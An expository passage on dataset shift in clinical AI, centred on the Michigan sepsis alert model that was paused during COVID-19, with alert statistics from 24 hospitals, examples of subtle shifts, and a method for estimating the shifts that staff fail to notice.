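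In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a model that warned staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, attribute the model's false alerts to changes in the patients during the COVID-19 pandemic. Fever became a weaker sign of the bacterial infections the model was meant to catch, because many patients now had fevers caused by a virus. In the terms used here, this was both a covariate shift, because the mix of patients changed, and a concept shift, because a fever now meant something different.

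Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) report in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* that nurses complained of too many alerts, and that the hospital paused the alerts three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient. The hospital's AI governing committee, which was responsible for the model, made that decision in response to the nurses' complaints. Neither account mentions whether the nurses thought about the model's training data, which they did not need to do to notice that something was wrong.

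Wong and colleagues counted alerts at 24 hospitals, including Michigan's, to see whether the complaints matched the number of alerts. The table shows combined daily averages for selected weeks around each hospital's first COVID-19 case.

| Week beginning | Patients | Alerts per day | Patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| First case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
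| 1 week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |

In the eight weeks before the first case, the weekly averages ranged from 863 to 983 alerts a day. They first rose above that range two weeks after the first case. If Michigan followed the same pattern, it paused the alerts within about two weeks of the first unusual total.

A single nurse could have noticed the change in that time. Suppose she has five patients a day, each with the average chance of an alert. If that chance rises from 9 to 21 per cent, the share of days on which she gets at least one alert rises from 38 to 69 per cent. She could learn little from a single day, but over ten days the expected number of alerts rises from 4.5 to 10.5. She could also discuss the alerts with colleagues, which participants in the experiments could not do.

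More alerts do not prove that the model had become less accurate. Hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. The cancellations can explain only part of the rise in the percentage, because the total number of alerts also rose. Even if none of the missing patients would have caused an alert, 953 alerts among 6,634 patients would be only 14 per cent. The rest of the rise must have come from patients who were sicker or different, and some of them may have needed attention. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, and they point out that even correct alerts can be disruptive when staff are overstretched.

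The nurses' response fits the experiments in which people judged a model by its answers and not by its inputs. They responded faster than the urn experiments might suggest, but the shift was also much easier to notice. Everyone in the hospital knew about the pandemic, and the resulting change in the model's output interrupted their work.

### Shifts that nobody reported

Staff get much less warning that a model is failing when it misses patients than when it gives false alarms. DHInsights' *Predictive models need monitoring to avoid dataset shifts* describes a study of the Michigan model using data from almost 40,000 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019. The model missed two thirds of sepsis cases and often gave false alarms. The article links these failures to the pandemic, but the data were from before it. Nurses can complain about false alarms, but they are less likely to notice a missing alert,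 especially if a doctor recognises the sepsis anyway.

Ordinary variation can also hide such a change. Suppose a fifth of the 953 daily alerts were correct, and a shift then caused the model to miss a third of those cases. The daily total would fall to about 890, well within the range of the eight weeks before the pandemic.

Finlayson and colleagues call the Michigan case an extreme example and say that many causes of dataset shift are more subtle. Their *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”* collects several that researchers discovered by analysing data:

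- A model that predicted deaths in intensive care suddenly became less accurate after a change of software altered how the hospital recorded the same measurements.
- A model for hip fractures relied heavily on which scanner had taken the x-ray.
- Ink marks that surgeons draw on the skin changed a melanoma classifier's specificity, the share of harmless spots that it correctly cleared, by up to 40 per cent.

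A doctor could not have seen the first change by looking at her patients. She could easily see the ink, but would have little reason to think it mattered, since it does not stop her from recognising a melanoma. As in the laboratory, people can see a difference and still not infer that a model will do worse.

Finlayson and colleagues advise clinicians to watch for predictions that conflict with their own judgement, and to ask often whether anything about their practice is unusual or has recently changed. Lu and Yin's participants did the first without being told to, but it fails when the clinician and the model make the same mistakes. Asking about changes could reveal a new scanner or a new group of patients before any errors appear, provided someone tells the clinician about changes she can't see. Automatic detectors could help with those, but Khattak, Subasri and colleagues (2023), in *MLHOps*,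 note that organisations managing their models by hand typically lack continuous monitoring. Without it, staff complaints may be the only record of a shift.

Records that include only the shifts staff noticed make people look more perceptive than they are. Suppose 100 harmful shifts occur, 20 obvious and 80 subtle, and staff notice 90 per cent of the obvious ones and 10 per cent of the subtle ones. The records will contain 18 obvious shifts and 8 subtle ones. A reader would conclude that staff noticed every shift and that most shifts were obvious, when staff missed 74 of the 100 and most were subtle.

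To estimate how many shifts staff miss, hospitals need a second list that does not depend on complaints. They could regularly compare a model's predictions with what happened to patients and check which of the harmful shifts staff had already reported. Suppose staff report 20 shifts, this audit finds 30, and 10 are on both lists. Staff caught a third of the shifts the audit found. If the two lists are independent, staff probably also caught about a third of all shifts, so the estimated total is 20 × 30 / 10, or 60.

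The lists are unlikely to be fully independent, because a large shift such as the pandemic would probably appear on both and a small one could be missing from both. The true total would then be more than 60, and staff would have noticed less than a third.
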